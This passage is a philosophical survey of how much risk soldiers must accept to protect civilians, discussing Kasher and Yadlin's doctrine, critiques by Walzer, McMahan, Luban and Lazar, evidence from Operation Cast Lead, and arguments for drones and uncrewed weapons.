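In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin refined the idea. They wrote that control depends on being able to impose one's will, "even through battle", and that a state does not lose it merely because a hostile force resists. By this definition, Manara stays under Israeli control, but the Israeli army could also impose its will by battle on a street in Gaza. The remaining difference is that Israel has established authority in Manara and, on their account, none in Gaza. So the argument depends on something very close to the jurisdiction that Margalit and Walzer had dismissed.

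The fourth version of the story shows why this is a problem. Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah holds in Manara rank above the Israeli soldiers who come to retake it, but the same villagers rank below those soldiers if Hezbollah holds them in their own village across the border. The fighters, the weapons and the danger to the soldiers could be the same in both places. It is hard to see why being at home should weaken the villagers' claim against being killed.

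Khalidi adds that effective control has little to do with terrorism. Much terrorism takes place inside the state that is fighting it, whereas armies in ordinary wars between states usually attack territory they do not control. If the argument about control works in Gaza, it should also allow any army invading a foreign country to put its soldiers ahead of the civilians there, a conclusion Kasher and Yadlin do not want.

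### Warnings, and costs without danger

Walzer's revision of double effect asks a soldier to accept "costs to himself", and in their June reply Kasher and Yadlin claimed to have met that condition. The army had dropped leaflets, fired non-lethal warning shots and made more than 150,000 phone calls to people living near its targets, efforts they called unprecedented. They wrote that a "cost" in this sense "does not require jeopardy". Their reading has some support, since warnings may impose a real cost on an army by giving up surprise and letting its target escape.

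Margalit and Walzer answered with the example of the free-fire zones in Vietnam, and thought that finding out who had stayed behind would probably put soldiers at risk. That risk is less certain for an army that can watch a street from the air, although a camera will not find someone who is ill in a back bedroom. Kasher and Yadlin later accepted that some people stay after any warning, but said that the army should then rely on proportionality and on further efforts that do not endanger its soldiers.

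A warning also does little to help people who have nowhere safe to go. In August the political scientist Shlomo Avineri criticised Margalit and Walzer in a letter to the magazine, and the same issue carried a letter from the historian Zeev Sternhell criticising the army. Sternhell described the shelling of the home of Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, a Gaza doctor well known in Israel. On 16 January 2009 two tank shells killed three of the doctor's daughters and a niece. The defence ministry later wrote that the doctor alone was responsible because he had ignored warnings to leave. Sternhell asked where the family should have gone, given that soldiers took anyone moving in the streets for an enemy fighter.

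Avineri thought it preposterous to expect an army to care for enemy civilians as it cares for its own. Margalit and Walzer answered that they were not asking for that. In their view, a state owes its own citizens, but not foreigners, health care, schooling and protection from attack. It may even risk soldiers to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did in the Entebbe raid, without having to do the same for others. But when its own attack endangers people, they argued, their nationality makes no difference. Menahem Yaari, the president of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, compared their position to the commandment against killing, which does not vary with the nationality of the victim (Yaari, Margalit and Walzer 2009).

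Sloane has two good objections to the guideline. It ties the standard to how much the attacker values its own civilians, so North Korea's government could meet it by treating South Koreans as carelessly as its own people. And no army has ever treated its own civilians and foreign civilians equally, which makes the guideline a poor candidate for law. He also argues that a state may show its own civilians some partiality, as a father would save his daughter before several strangers, although it may show less when it is killing people than when it is choosing whom to rescue. Even if he is right, this helps Kasher and Yadlin only a little, because he defends partiality between two groups of civilians and they need it to extend to soldiers.

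The idea of a citizen in uniform might supply the missing step. In a letter to the New York Review of Books in September, the historian Shmuel Galai described Israel's conscripts and reservists as civilians bearing arms. Margalit and Walzer agreed that this explains why Israelis feel their army's losses so keenly, but did not accept it as a moral category, since soldiers are combatants however an army recruits them. A conscript did not choose his position, which gives his own state a strong reason not to waste his life but a weaker reason to shift the danger to a family who did not choose theirs either.

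### "Justified" risk and "some" risk

Walzer and his critics returned to the question in the journal *Philosophia* in 2016. Walzer had proposed that soldiers should minimise civilian deaths even at "some risk" to themselves, as long as this did not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin objected that an army could not operate under this rule. If each soldier decided how much risk to accept, the unit could not coordinate, and if each brigade commander decided, a soldier's chance of survival would depend on his commander's personal values. They argued that the state owes soldiers a clearer answer than "some".

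They also argued that Walzer's proviso, that soldiers may not take risks that endanger the mission, leaves almost nothing of his rule. Soldiers who try to separate fighters from their neighbours before an attack lose surprise and reveal where they are, so the proviso would rule out the attempt. This is true of some missions, as in their example of fighters about to launch a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot, where a company of infantry would arrive too late to stop them. The argument is less convincing when the fighters are surrounded and the soldiers have plenty of time.

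Walzer had said that soldiers should bear more of the risk because they have weapons and training, while civilians are vulnerable. Kasher and Yadlin replied with a list of dangers that only soldiers face:

- The enemy aims at soldiers, whereas soldiers do not usually aim at the fighters' neighbours.
- Soldiers may run into mines, improvised bombs and tunnels dug for ambush or kidnapping, and civilians hiding in their basements do not.
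- Soldiers cannot fully protect themselves while they are fighting, but civilians usually can by leaving for a while or taking cover at home.

*Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* (Walzer, 2016) compares this list with the numbers of soldiers and civilians killed and injured in the wars from Korea and Vietnam to Afghanistan and Gaza, and judges that civilians faced far greater danger. The last item on the list is the weakest. The family in Frank Richards's village had taken cover at home, and they were in danger because soldiers might throw a grenade into the cellar.

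Kasher and Yadlin deny that they believe in "zero risk". Kasher called the charge groundless in 2009, because soldiers in Gaza faced snipers, mortars and booby-trapped houses, and everyone expected them to go on fighting. In 2016 he and Yadlin said that the real choice was between "justified" and "excessive" risk. Walzer took "justified" to mean whatever risk the military mission requires and "excessive" to mean any risk beyond that for the sake of civilians. If so, soldiers owe civilians no additional risk. Both sides have a point, since the doctrine allows the state to put soldiers in great danger for the mission, but not in additional danger for the sake of civilians.

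Kasher and Yadlin's own example supports Walzer's reading. A fighter hides in a building with civilians inside. The army can bomb the building, send in infantry to bring the civilians out, or use an armoured tractor to start collapsing the walls until the civilians leave and the fighter surrenders. Kasher and Yadlin choose the tractor, which seems right if it works as they describe. They also say that sending in infantry would be inappropriate, because the soldiers would face high risk only to reduce collateral damage. An army without a tractor would therefore have to bomb the building, if that were proportionate, or leave the fighter alone.

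Walzer thinks that Kasher and Yadlin's commitment to proportionality undermines their position. Suppose that a target justifies at most five civilian deaths (the numbers are invented). If shelling would kill three civilians, Kasher and Yadlin would shell, while Walzer would first ask whether soldiers could go in at an acceptable risk and kill fewer. If shelling would kill ten, none of them would allow it. The army must then give up the target or send soldiers in, which puts them in more danger to avoid killing too many civilians. Walzer concludes that anyone who takes proportionality seriously must also accept that soldiers should take "some risk", however vague that requirement is.

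Kasher and Yadlin could reply that this risk is "justified" because an assault has become the only permissible way to carry out the mission. That reply is consistent, but they would be accepting that the lives of foreign civilians can be part of the reason for endangering a conscript, which the soldier's question was meant to rule out. They make such cases rarer by counting the soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage. If avoiding an assault raised the limit in the example from five deaths to twelve, the army could shell after all.

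Walzer thought it presumptuous for philosophers to set an exact level of risk for soldiers from their offices. Officers have to ask whether another method would kill fewer civilians, and whether the danger to their own soldiers falls within an acceptable range. This standard is vague, but an officer applying Kasher and Yadlin's rules must make a similar judgement whenever he decides whether the harm to civilians would be "excessive" under the proportionality rule.

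### Whether a state can permit its soldiers to harm others

McMahan raises the most serious objection to the doctrine. He first notes that the value of a soldier's life does not support ranking soldiers above foreign civilians, because if a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, the two count equally. Kasher and Yadlin therefore depend on the state's special duty to its citizens, and McMahan argues that this duty cannot justify the ranking either.

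In his analogy, a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand. Because she has a special duty to protect him, she tells him to do everything he can to stay safe, even if bystanders come to harm as a side effect. Her instruction does not make it permissible for him to shift the danger onto them. He could hardly justify himself to an injured bystander by saying he was helping his mother fulfil her duty. If it would be wrong for him to harm the bystanders as an orphan, having a mother with a duty to protect him does not make it right. Likewise, a state's duty to its soldiers cannot permit them to inflict more harm on foreign civilians than would otherwise be permissible.

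McMahan points out an odd consequence of basing the permission to put one's own soldiers first on a state's duty to its citizens. Palestinian fighters would then never have that permission, however just their cause, because they have no state to owe them that duty.

He also considers a more modest reading, on which a state may not demand that a citizen sacrifice his life for a foreigner. Even then, the state could not pass the sacrifice on to foreign civilians. If it could win only by asking too much of its soldiers or by doing impermissible harm to civilians, it would have to accept defeat.

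Kasher and Yadlin could answer McMahan's objection by saying that the soldiers' permission to fire comes from double effect and proportionality, which apply to everyone, and that the state's duty to its soldiers only determines which of several permissible attacks it should order. In the errand story, the son would already be entitled to take the route that endangers bystanders, and his mother would merely be telling him to use it. This answer works only by assuming that soldiers may protect themselves by choosing the more harmful of two proportionate attacks, which Margalit and Walzer deny. The errand story does not settle that dispute, but it does show that the answer must come from what soldiers owe the people they endanger rather than from the state's relationship with its soldiers.

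Another published reply is written as a dialogue in which a commander, speaking for the state, gives a soldier four reasons to accept the danger. Soldiers and civilians have had different amounts of choice, the operation will affect them differently, they have different obligations to the state, and putting soldiers' safety first is likely to have bad consequences.

The argument from choice is the weakest, since a conscript did not choose to serve. Kasher and Yadlin also say that some neighbours stay by choice, to shelter a fighter or protect their property. But others are too ill to move or have nowhere to go, and an army firing from a distance often cannot tell them apart. The argument from obligation seems stronger. Even a conscript serves a state that protects him and his family, while the fighter's neighbour owes that state nothing and gains nothing from its success.

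Walzer agrees that a democratic government must give its soldiers reasons for the risks it asks them to take, and says that trying not to kill innocent people is one such reason. Kasher and Yadlin call this weak because the soldier is not attacking innocent people either. That may be true of his aims, but the question of whether he should take the risk arises only because his side's fire is about to kill some of them.

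### What the doctrine changed in Gaza

The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted 1,419 Palestinians killed in Operation Cast Lead, 1,167 of them noncombatants. Ten Israeli soldiers died, four of them by friendly fire. Kasher distrusts any count from Gaza, but the difference between the two death tolls is far too large to be a counting error. Many Israelis believed that the doctrine had shaped the fighting. McMahan thought it reasonable to assume that the planners had at least taken it into account, given the positions its creators held.

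The evidence of a connection is circumstantial. Kasher and Yadlin wrote that their committee had presented its final document to the chief of staff and to generals involved in fighting terrorism. Khalidi quotes a television report in which the commander of the Paratroop Brigade, Colonel Herzl Halevy, told his troops before the operation to put completing the mission first, protecting soldiers' lives second and limiting harm to Palestinian civilians last. This is close to Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, but an officer unfamiliar with their work might well have given the same order. A junior officer at a brigade headquarters described the policy to the *Independent* as "literally zero risk to the soldiers".

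Some of the testimony describes orders that the doctrine forbids. One soldier recalled his commander telling the troops to shoot if they were unsure. Others said officers had told them to disregard the distinction between combatants and noncombatants. Kasher and Yadlin require reliable, up-to-date evidence before an army treats someone as involved in terror, and Kasher says the ban on attacking civilians who are not near any fighters is absolute. The officers who gave these orders may still have picked up the doctrine's general message that soldiers' lives came first.

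Khalidi concedes that the human rights reports on the operation do not demonstrate a direct causal link between the doctrine and the violence, but he concludes that some of the violence can be traced directly to it. He describes the doctrine as an officially approved code, but its official standing is doubtful. By his own account, the army had not published it or put it on its website. In August 2009 Margalit and Walzer judged from an army spokesman's comments on a newspaper debate that the official position was closer to theirs than to Kasher and Yadlin's. They added that this position had plainly not guided the troops who shelled the Abu al-Aish home.

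The army had other reasons to avoid losses. Sternhell thought the government had learned from the 2006 war in Lebanon that Israelis would not accept another offensive with heavy casualties, and that the doctrine provided ideological cover for a decision made for that reason. Margalit and Walzer thought the army feared the kidnapping of soldiers even more than their deaths, because Hamas was demanding the release of hundreds of prisoners in exchange for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit. *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009), a post on the blog South Jerusalem, describes a pamphlet that the army rabbinate circulated during the Gaza war, which recommended firepower from a distance to protect soldiers. The army's chief rabbi said he had not seen it beforehand.

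Deaths were also becoming more uneven before Kasher and Yadlin published the doctrine in 2005. Khalidi reports that the number of Palestinians killed in the occupied territories for each Israeli killed rose steadily from five in 2002 to 48 in 2007. The doctrine and the war in Lebanon may have added to this rise, but neither can have started it, because it began before both. The doctrine probably made it easier for commanders to defend a policy they already had strong reasons to adopt.

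## How much risk soldiers must accept

Margalit and Walzer say that soldiers need not take suicidal risks for civilians, or risks that would make the mission impossibly difficult. Most real decisions involve much smaller risks, and Walzer's "some risk" gives a commander little help with them. Luban agrees that nobody can say precisely how much risk soldiers must accept. But he thinks a commander can compare the danger a tactic removes from soldiers with the danger it adds to civilians, and that the tactic is wrong if it adds far more danger than it removes.

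### The exchange rate between soldiers and civilians

Luban's two tactics, fighting at close quarters and firing from a distance, each put both soldiers and civilians at risk. The risk transfer ratio is C/S, where C is the extra risk civilians face if the army fires from a distance and S is the risk soldiers avoid. In an invented example, entering a building gives each soldier a 3% chance of being killed and each resident a 2% chance, while an air strike changes those figures to 1% and 12%. C is then 10 percentage points and S is 2, so the strike adds five percentage points of risk for each resident for every point it removes for each soldier.

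Commanders can seldom calculate this ratio. An army may know how many of its troops were hurt per hundred houses searched, but more often an officer has only a sense that something is "pretty risky". Luban uses the ratio mainly to draw attention to how much danger civilians bear for each bit of safety soldiers gain.

He illustrates it with Frank Richards at the cellar door, using made-up odds. If Richards shouts a warning and there are Germans inside, he has a 50% chance of death or injury because they may come out shooting, but any civilians inside will be unharmed. If he throws the grenade without warning, he is safe, but any civilians inside will be killed or hurt. By not warning them, he puts a 100% risk on the civilians to spare himself a 50% risk, a ratio of 2:1.

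However, Richards does not know who is in the cellar. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, shouting exposes him to a 5% risk, a tenth of the earlier 50%. Luban leaves the civilians' risk at 100%, which gives a ratio of 20:1. He thinks people often miss this step because they picture the ambush vividly and forget how unlikely it is.

Luban multiplies Richards's risk by the chance that Germans are inside, but does not multiply the civilians' risk by the chance that civilians are inside. Doing both gives 90% against 5%, or 18:1, which does not change his conclusion about Richards. The correction matters more in villages where many cellars hold Germans. The table keeps his other assumptions and adds that every occupied cellar holds either Germans or civilians.

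| Occupied cellars that hold Germans | Risk to Richards if he shouts | Risk to civilians if he does not | Risk transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 18:1 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 2:1 |
| 67% | 33% | 33% | 1:1 |
| 90% | 45% | 10% | about 1:4.5 |

On these odds, keeping quiet puts more risk on civilians than it spares Richards unless at least two thirds of the occupied cellars hold Germans. Luban also allows for a village where that many do. Richards might know that nearly all the villagers had fled the places he had already passed through, and that those who stayed never hid in their cellars.

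The table also leaves out how many people are in each cellar. If a family of six is sheltering there, silence endangers six lives to protect one. Luban measures the risk to a single civilian in the cellar example, but he counts lives when he discusses the law. He argues there that an army may not save soldiers by a method that it expects to kill more additional civilians than the number of soldiers saved. Counting lives seems the better measure for a bomb, since a 10% risk to three neighbours is a much smaller harm than a 10% risk to three hundred.

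### Why Luban sets the limit at one to one

Luban starts from the idea that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal worth. Someone who puts a large risk on another person to escape a small one treats his own life as more valuable. Soldiers therefore may not choose a tactic that adds more risk to civilians than it removes from soldiers (a ratio above one). In the simplest version of this view, they may also refuse to accept more risk than they would spare civilians.

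Luban found some support among soldiers. In February 2009, soon after Israel's offensive in Gaza, he asked officers who taught ethics at West Point about "going in heavy" to protect troops, as the New York Times had reported some Israeli units doing. Three majors who had fought in Iraq and a colonel replied. One of the majors doubted that a soldier had to treat his own life as worth less than a civilian's, but said "he must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban calls the sample small and unrepresentative.

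People shift risks onto strangers in ordinary life. Someone who buys the largest car on the market is safer in a crash but makes crashes more dangerous for people in small cars, and few of us think the purchase is wrong. Luban thinks soldiers are more like people who do blasting work, because they create the danger themselves. He cites the 1868 English case *Rylands v Fletcher* for the old legal idea that a person whose activities damage someone else should bear the loss, even if he was not at fault.

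Luban thinks honour requires more than equal treatment. He classes soldiers with police officers and firefighters, who accept danger as part of their work. He therefore thinks soldiers should accept ratios below one, "perhaps significantly less than one", to protect civilians from the soldiers' own fire. At a ratio of one half, a soldier takes on two units of risk to spare a civilian one. Luban does not say how low the ratio should go, and he leaves this partly to people who know combat.

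The size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. Luban would hesitate to criticise Richards for keeping quiet if a shout really meant a 50% chance of death or injury, even though the ratio in that case is 2:1, which breaks Luban's own limit. His hesitation is consistent with that limit only if Richards can leave the cellar alone. Luban makes the same point about armies, which he says should keep their soldiers safe by not carrying out an operation if every way of fighting would put more risk on civilians than it spares soldiers.

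A small risk also grows with repetition. At a 5% risk per cellar, Richards would have about a 40% chance of being hurt by the time he had cleared ten occupied cellars, and about 64% after twenty, even though the ratio would be the same at every door. A limit on what an army can ask of a soldier therefore has to cover the whole campaign, much as Walzer distinguished a single raid from a long battle.

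Luban believes that bombing instead of sending in soldiers will almost always push the ratio above one, probably far above it, because trained soldiers have armour, medical support and comrades who will come back for them. Bohrer and Osiel dispute this in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (2013). Like Kasher and Yadlin, they stress that the enemy aims at soldiers. They add that the enemy may lawfully pursue soldiers who retreat but not civilians who flee. Soldiers who run away may also face a court martial, and medics must treat the wounded by need, whichever side they are on.

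Neither argument settles the matter, because the ratio depends on how much each risk changes between tactics. Suppose civilians face a 10% risk if soldiers go in and 11% if they use a small guided weapon, while the soldiers' risk falls from 2% to zero. The civilians are in far more danger than the soldiers under both tactics, yet the ratio is only one half, because the civilians' risk rises by one percentage point while the soldiers' falls by two. Luban is very probably right about a bomb that flattens a block. For smaller weapons, an army would have to judge each case.

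Bohrer and Osiel also test the one-to-one limit with a harder case. The enemy is holding a captured soldier in a house with an elderly couple who could not escape the fighting. Her company can rescue her, but the couple will probably die in the crossfire. Luban's rule seems to forbid the rescue, since two people would probably die to save one. Bohrer and Osiel think this undermines his claim that soldiers can rely on their comrades never to abandon them.

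### Soldiers as assets, and publics that will not accept losses

Some people defend a higher ratio by arguing that a soldier's life counts for more than a civilian's, because he wants to live just as much and the army also needs him as an "asset" for the mission. Luban calls this double counting. A soldier has a value as a human being that nobody may trade away, but as an asset he is a means to victory, and his commander may order him to take a risk that will probably kill him. Luban thinks that anyone who counts the soldier as an asset must set aside the soldier's personal interest in survival.

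A supporter of the argument could reply that a soldier who survives will go on to save other lives. Luban answers that anyone who speculates about the soldier's future must also speculate about the civilians' futures. The soldier may never fight again, and the woman in the next flat may be a surgeon who would have saved thousands.

Bohrer and Osiel reject the charge of double counting. They imagine that an enemy plans to assassinate a country's military chief of staff and that the country can stop it only by attacking first. They doubt that anyone would forbid the attack just because it would kill more than one foreign civilian. They also argue that a platoon is worth more to its army on a day when another operation depends on it. Because a soldier's usefulness varies while his worth as a person stays constant, they think the law should consider both.

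The chief of staff is a good example against a fixed limit of one to one, but his military importance explains the verdict without any appeal to his worth as a person. The example also has little bearing on most soldiers, whose loss seldom decides a battle. McMahan accepts that a just army may sometimes have to preserve its soldiers, even at greater harm to civilians, because otherwise it could not win. He adds that this reason has nothing to do with nationality, so an army that relies on it must be equally ready to let its own civilians die, or even to kill them as a side effect. This is a useful test, because an army that would never accept this for its own towns probably needs the soldiers less than it claims.

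Governments may also want to avoid losses so that voters don't turn against the war. Luban thinks President Clinton would not have intervened in Kosovo if it had required ground troops. A serious military argument for avoiding losses goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. An army wins by breaking the enemy's will to fight, so keeping up the will of its own people is a military necessity. Luban's examples are Rome, which refused to negotiate after Hannibal destroyed its legions, and North Vietnam, which outlasted the American public's patience.

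Luban rejects the reply that a nation unwilling to take losses has no right to victory, because a cause can be just even if few people are willing to die for it. He objects instead that the argument from public morale would allow an army to kill more foreign civilians as its own public became more faint-hearted, which would give governments a reason to encourage faint-heartedness. He adds that public morale is too indirect an advantage to count under the legal rule of proportionality.

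Governments still face pressure to limit their own losses. Bohrer and Osiel write that NATO relied less on air support in Afghanistan from 2009 and lost more soldiers. By their account, voters at home turned against the war, and NATO went back to air power. Bohrer and Osiel note that nobody disputes a government's right to consider its losses in deciding whether to go on fighting. Luban's argument is compatible with that right. He thinks a government that cannot persuade its public to accept the losses may end the war, but may not continue it by passing those losses to foreign civilians.

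Bohrer and Osiel think much of the dispute comes from treating different decisions as one. A government decides how hard to hit back after a border attack, a division commander decides whether to bomb a town or clear it on foot, and a company decides whether to rescue its captured soldier. International law judges the government's decision partly by the rules on resorting to war, and the other two by the rules on how war is fought. Bohrer and Osiel argue that Kasher and Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, and Luban each describe the law accurately at only one of these levels.

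The distinction helps in applying Luban's ratio. A division commander can estimate risks from hundreds of searches, whereas a soldier at a door has little evidence beyond what happened in the last street. It is less clear why the people in the building, who face the same bomb whoever orders it, should have a weaker claim when a more senior officer makes the decision.

### Civilians whom the war protects

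Luban's ratio treats all civilians alike. McMahan thinks soldiers may ask some civilians to bear more risk than others, depending on whom the fighting is meant to help. He considers only soldiers whose war is just, because in his view an unjust aim cannot outweigh the death of any innocent person.

He calls a civilian an expected beneficiary if the war lowers her overall risk of harm, including the new risk that her defenders create. Other gains from the war, such as sweets from the soldiers, are not enough. A bystander is someone the fighting endangers without lowering her overall risk.

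McMahan's main example is a war of humanitarian intervention. A government has imprisoned one hundred innocent civilians and says it will kill fifty of them, chosen at random. The intervening army has two ways to stop this. One will kill five of the hundred prisoners as a side effect, and the other will kill five civilians in a neutral country.

If the army does nothing, each prisoner has a 50% chance of survival. If it takes the option that kills five of them, each has a 95% chance. Before the attack, every prisoner has reason to want it, including the five who will die. Some of those five might have lived if the army had stayed away, but nobody will know which. The other option would kill neutral civilians, who gain nothing from the rescue. McMahan concludes that the army should choose the option that kills prisoners.

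McMahan thinks that an army may shift harm from victims of persecution to bystanders only if doing so greatly reduces the total harm to innocent people. Many people feel that the victims have suffered enough and that others should share the burden. He sees some truth in this, particularly if outsiders had a duty to help anyway. But someone whom an attacker has already beaten may not break a passer-by's arm to save his own just because he has already suffered.

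Another difficulty is that a civilian's prospects change during a war. A family may stand to gain from the intervention when it begins, but be certain to die a month later when the army has to bomb the bridge beside their house. McMahan answers that soldiers could not carry out a strategy if every attack had to benefit everyone it endangered, so it matters whether the family stood to gain when the army adopted the strategy. This answer works for a one-night rescue but is less convincing for a long war. A plan that was good for a town in March may be bad for it by June, and the army can revise the plan.

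McMahan then changes the example so that the soldiers can save the prisoners by a method that will almost certainly kill five soldiers and no prisoners. It may now seem fair to choose the attack that kills five prisoners, since the prisoners gain from the rescue and the soldiers do not. This might seem fair even if the method that spares the prisoners would kill fewer than five soldiers, which would put the ratio above one and break Luban's limit. McMahan thinks other considerations usually defeat this conclusion.

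### What soldiers owe because of their job

One reason for soldiers to accept risk is that they have promised to do so and are paid for it. McMahan imagines a gang beating an innocent person. A police officer can stop the beating in two ways. The first is safe for the officer but will injure the victim, though less badly than the gang would. The second will injure only the officer, and less severely. The officer should choose the second. A passer-by could choose the first, and the victim would have no complaint.

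He makes the same comparison for war. If private individuals in Kosovo could have stopped the killing of Albanians either by sacrificing some of their own lives or by a method that killed an equal number of Albanians, they would have been permitted to choose the second, because nobody had a right to their help. Soldiers, however, have a professional duty to take additional risks.

The argument is simple for people who volunteer in peacetime, but conscripts never agreed to the job, which was the difficulty Kasher's soldier raised. McMahan replies that people sometimes have a duty to serve. If a country needs an army to defend itself, and conscription is the fairest way to raise one, a conscript may be morally required to accept the job and its risks. The same applies to civilians who ought to enlist after a sudden invasion.

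McMahan's argument is weaker for two groups. He is unsure whether people who enlist because they are too poor to do anything else have really consented to the risks. Someone the state conscripted unjustly, with no duty to serve, has no professional duty to take extra risks for civilians, though he may have other reasons to take them. McMahan thinks this second case is rare in a just war, since a country that has to conscript people for one usually does so because they are neglecting a duty to enlist.

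That is plausible for a country fighting off an invasion, but much less so for an optional war abroad. McMahan himself says the point about unjust conscription may be especially clear in such wars.

The professional argument is also limited because soldiers are not employed to protect the other side's civilians, whereas a police officer's job is to protect the victim of the beating. The law scholar Iddo Porat, whom Luban quotes, holds that a soldier's job is to protect only the civilians of his own country.

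Luban replies much as Margalit and Walzer replied to Avineri. He argues that a soldier's job is to protect only his fellow citizens from the enemy, but he must protect everyone from his own violence, just as a driver must take as much care to avoid pedestrians abroad as at home. Luban adds that soldiers may take heroic risks for their own people that they would not take for strangers, but the minimum level of care must be the same for both.

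McMahan makes a similar argument from the difference between killing and letting die. A soldier who bombs a building to avoid the danger of taking the stairs kills the residents, whereas if he takes the stairs, he at most allows himself to be killed. Most people think it is worse to kill than to let someone die, and that a person may not save her own life by an act that also kills an innocent bystander. McMahan infers that a soldier must not kill an innocent person even if the alternative is to let himself be killed. This may hold even if the innocent person stands to gain from the war.

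McMahan's limit on harming bystanders is stricter than Luban's. He says that defensive action may harm them only if it prevents significantly greater harm. He gives no figure, but if "significantly" meant three times as great, soldiers could cause one bystander's death only to save at least three of their own, a ratio of one third. The mission may also save other people, whose lives also count.

In wars of national defence, soldiers have a third reason to accept risk. The people they are defending include their relatives and friends, and soldiers are usually younger, fitter and better trained than civilians. This gives them a special reason not to harm their own civilians, but no extra reason to spare the enemy's. When they attack on foreign soil, their duty to accept risk therefore rests mostly on the rule against killing. McMahan thinks NATO could justifiably have shifted some of the risk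 of the Kosovo war to the Albanians it was defending, though far less than it did, while civilians who gain nothing from a war have the strongest protection.

McMahan argues that the traditional rules for fighting do not address how much risk soldiers must accept. One attack might save several thousand people and kill two civilians, while another would succeed equally well and kill no civilians, but four of the attacking soldiers would die. The first attack does not target civilians, is proportionate and kills fewer innocent people overall. He thinks just war theory needs a new principle for dividing harm fairly between soldiers and civilians. The legal duty to take feasible precautions applies to this case, but it does not specify whether losing four soldiers is feasible.

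### What soldiers owe to one another

Soldiers often say they fight for one another. Lazar (2013), in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, cites a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen who had fought in North Africa and Sicily. Asked what kept them going, they most often named the wish to get the job finished, followed by solidarity with the group and thoughts of home. Hardly any mentioned idealism or self-preservation.

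Lazar, an Australian philosopher, argues that loyalty between comrades can be a moral reason. Soldiers who have trained and fought together know one another unusually well and routinely risk their lives for one another. He thinks such good relationships strengthen the ordinary duty to protect someone in two ways. A soldier must accept greater danger to save a comrade than to save a stranger, and the duty to the comrade weighs more heavily against the claims of other people. Most philosophers accept the first point but deny that loyalty can justify killing an innocent third person.

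Lazar defends the second point with an example about meteors. If a meteor is about to kill five strangers, Alice may deflect it even though it will then kill one other innocent person, Carl. If she must choose between saving the five and saving Ben, whom she loves, she may save Ben. Lazar reasons that her duty to Ben outweighs her duty to the five, which in turn outweighs her duty not to kill Carl. Her duty to Ben therefore outweighs her duty not to kill Carl, so she may deflect a meteor from Ben even if it will kill Carl instead.

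The argument is weakest at the choice between Ben and the five. Perhaps Alice may save Ben because morality does not require her to bear such a terrible loss, rather than because her duty to him is weightier. If so, her permission to save Ben does not show that she may kill Carl, unless she could also kill him to avoid a loss of her own. Lazar considers this reading and thinks it misdescribes how people care about those they love. In *A Reply to McMahan*, he reports McMahan's central objection, which was that Lazar had not explained how duties to loved ones could override the duty not to kill an innocent person intentionally.

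Lazar's claim covers only deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend, and he defends it for cases in which one innocent person dies to save one comrade. Comrades who deserve the harm they face may have no claim to this protection, and loyalty between people who have committed atrocities together creates no duty to protect. Soldiers on both sides can have duties to protect their comrades, so McMahan's complaint that stateless fighters would have no right to protect themselves does not apply to this argument. Lazar adds that surrender is sometimes the best way to protect one's comrades.

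Luban had already answered an earlier version of the argument, based on duties to fellow citizens. He pointed out that an army can usually protect its own people and still fight at close quarters, so duties to people at home give no reason to bomb. That reply does not work for comrades, who are the ones in danger if the army goes in. Lazar's argument is also helped by relying on close personal ties and leaving duties to compatriots aside. *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza* (2025) replies to McMahan's later writing on Gaza and objects that he bases special duties on shared nationality alone.

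Yet armies create some of the loyalty among soldiers. Luban reports research by the ethicist Michael Gross on medical staff who had to choose between a wounded comrade and another patient. Officers at the Walter Reed military hospital overwhelmingly said they would treat the American first, "because he's our brother". Ten out of nineteen Israeli medics would also treat their comrade first, even if he was less badly hurt. Among American military doctors who had served in the 1991 Gulf War, about two thirds thought that only medical need should decide who is treated first, and 22% would treat wounded enemy prisoners only after all allied patients. Luban concludes that impartiality survives surprisingly well in war. He adds that such loyalty cannot settle what soldiers owe to outsiders, because otherwise an army could reduce its obligations to civilians by training its soldiers to care more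 about one another.

In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Lazar (2017) also argues that killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers, partly because civilians are more vulnerable and less able to reduce the dangers that others impose on them. He is writing mainly about intentional killing, but vulnerability seems just as relevant to a family living below a target. In *Harming Civilians and the Associative Duties of Soldiers*, Van Goozen (2016) accepts that loyalty to comrades might justify putting their safety first in an individual case, but argues that soldiers cannot normally use this justification because of features peculiar to their situation.

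## The case for sending machines instead of soldiers

Most reasons for sparing soldiers, including loyalty between comrades, matter only if a soldier has to face the danger. If a platoon can send a machine into a building with families inside, its commander may no longer have to choose between the safety of his soldiers and that of the families. Defenders of uncrewed weapons, both remote and autonomous, think an army owes it to its soldiers to send the machine. They also think the machine can be safer for civilians, because no soldier has to shoot early to save himself. The second claim matters more for risk transfer, since a machine that protected only the soldiers could move the danger to the families.

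### The principle of unnecessary risk

The American philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser defended piloted drones in *Moral Predators* (2010) by appealing to the duty to soldiers. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary and potentially lethal risk, even for the sake of a just action. By this principle, an officer who sends a soldier to cut the wires of a roadside bomb while a bomb-disposal robot sits unused in the truck wrongs that soldier, even if he comes back unhurt.

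For aircraft, the principle requires an army to use a drone in place of a crewed aircraft if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". Riesen (2022) quotes this condition, the main one, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. The duty applies only to just actions, so an aggressor cannot appeal to it. The drone must also be at least as discriminating as the crewed aircraft, because Strawser does not let an army protect its pilots by putting civilians in more danger. Strong enough opposing reasons can override the duty. In 2010 Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were that strong, and he limited his case to drones with a human pilot.

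The condition about discrimination separates Strawser from Kasher and Yadlin. Using a drone that saved a pilot but caused one more foreign bystander to die could satisfy their doctrine if the harm stayed proportionate, but it would fail Strawser's test.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller finds Strawser's argument persuasive. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that exposing soldiers to avoidable danger only adds to the deaths, and that many of those soldiers never chose to fight.

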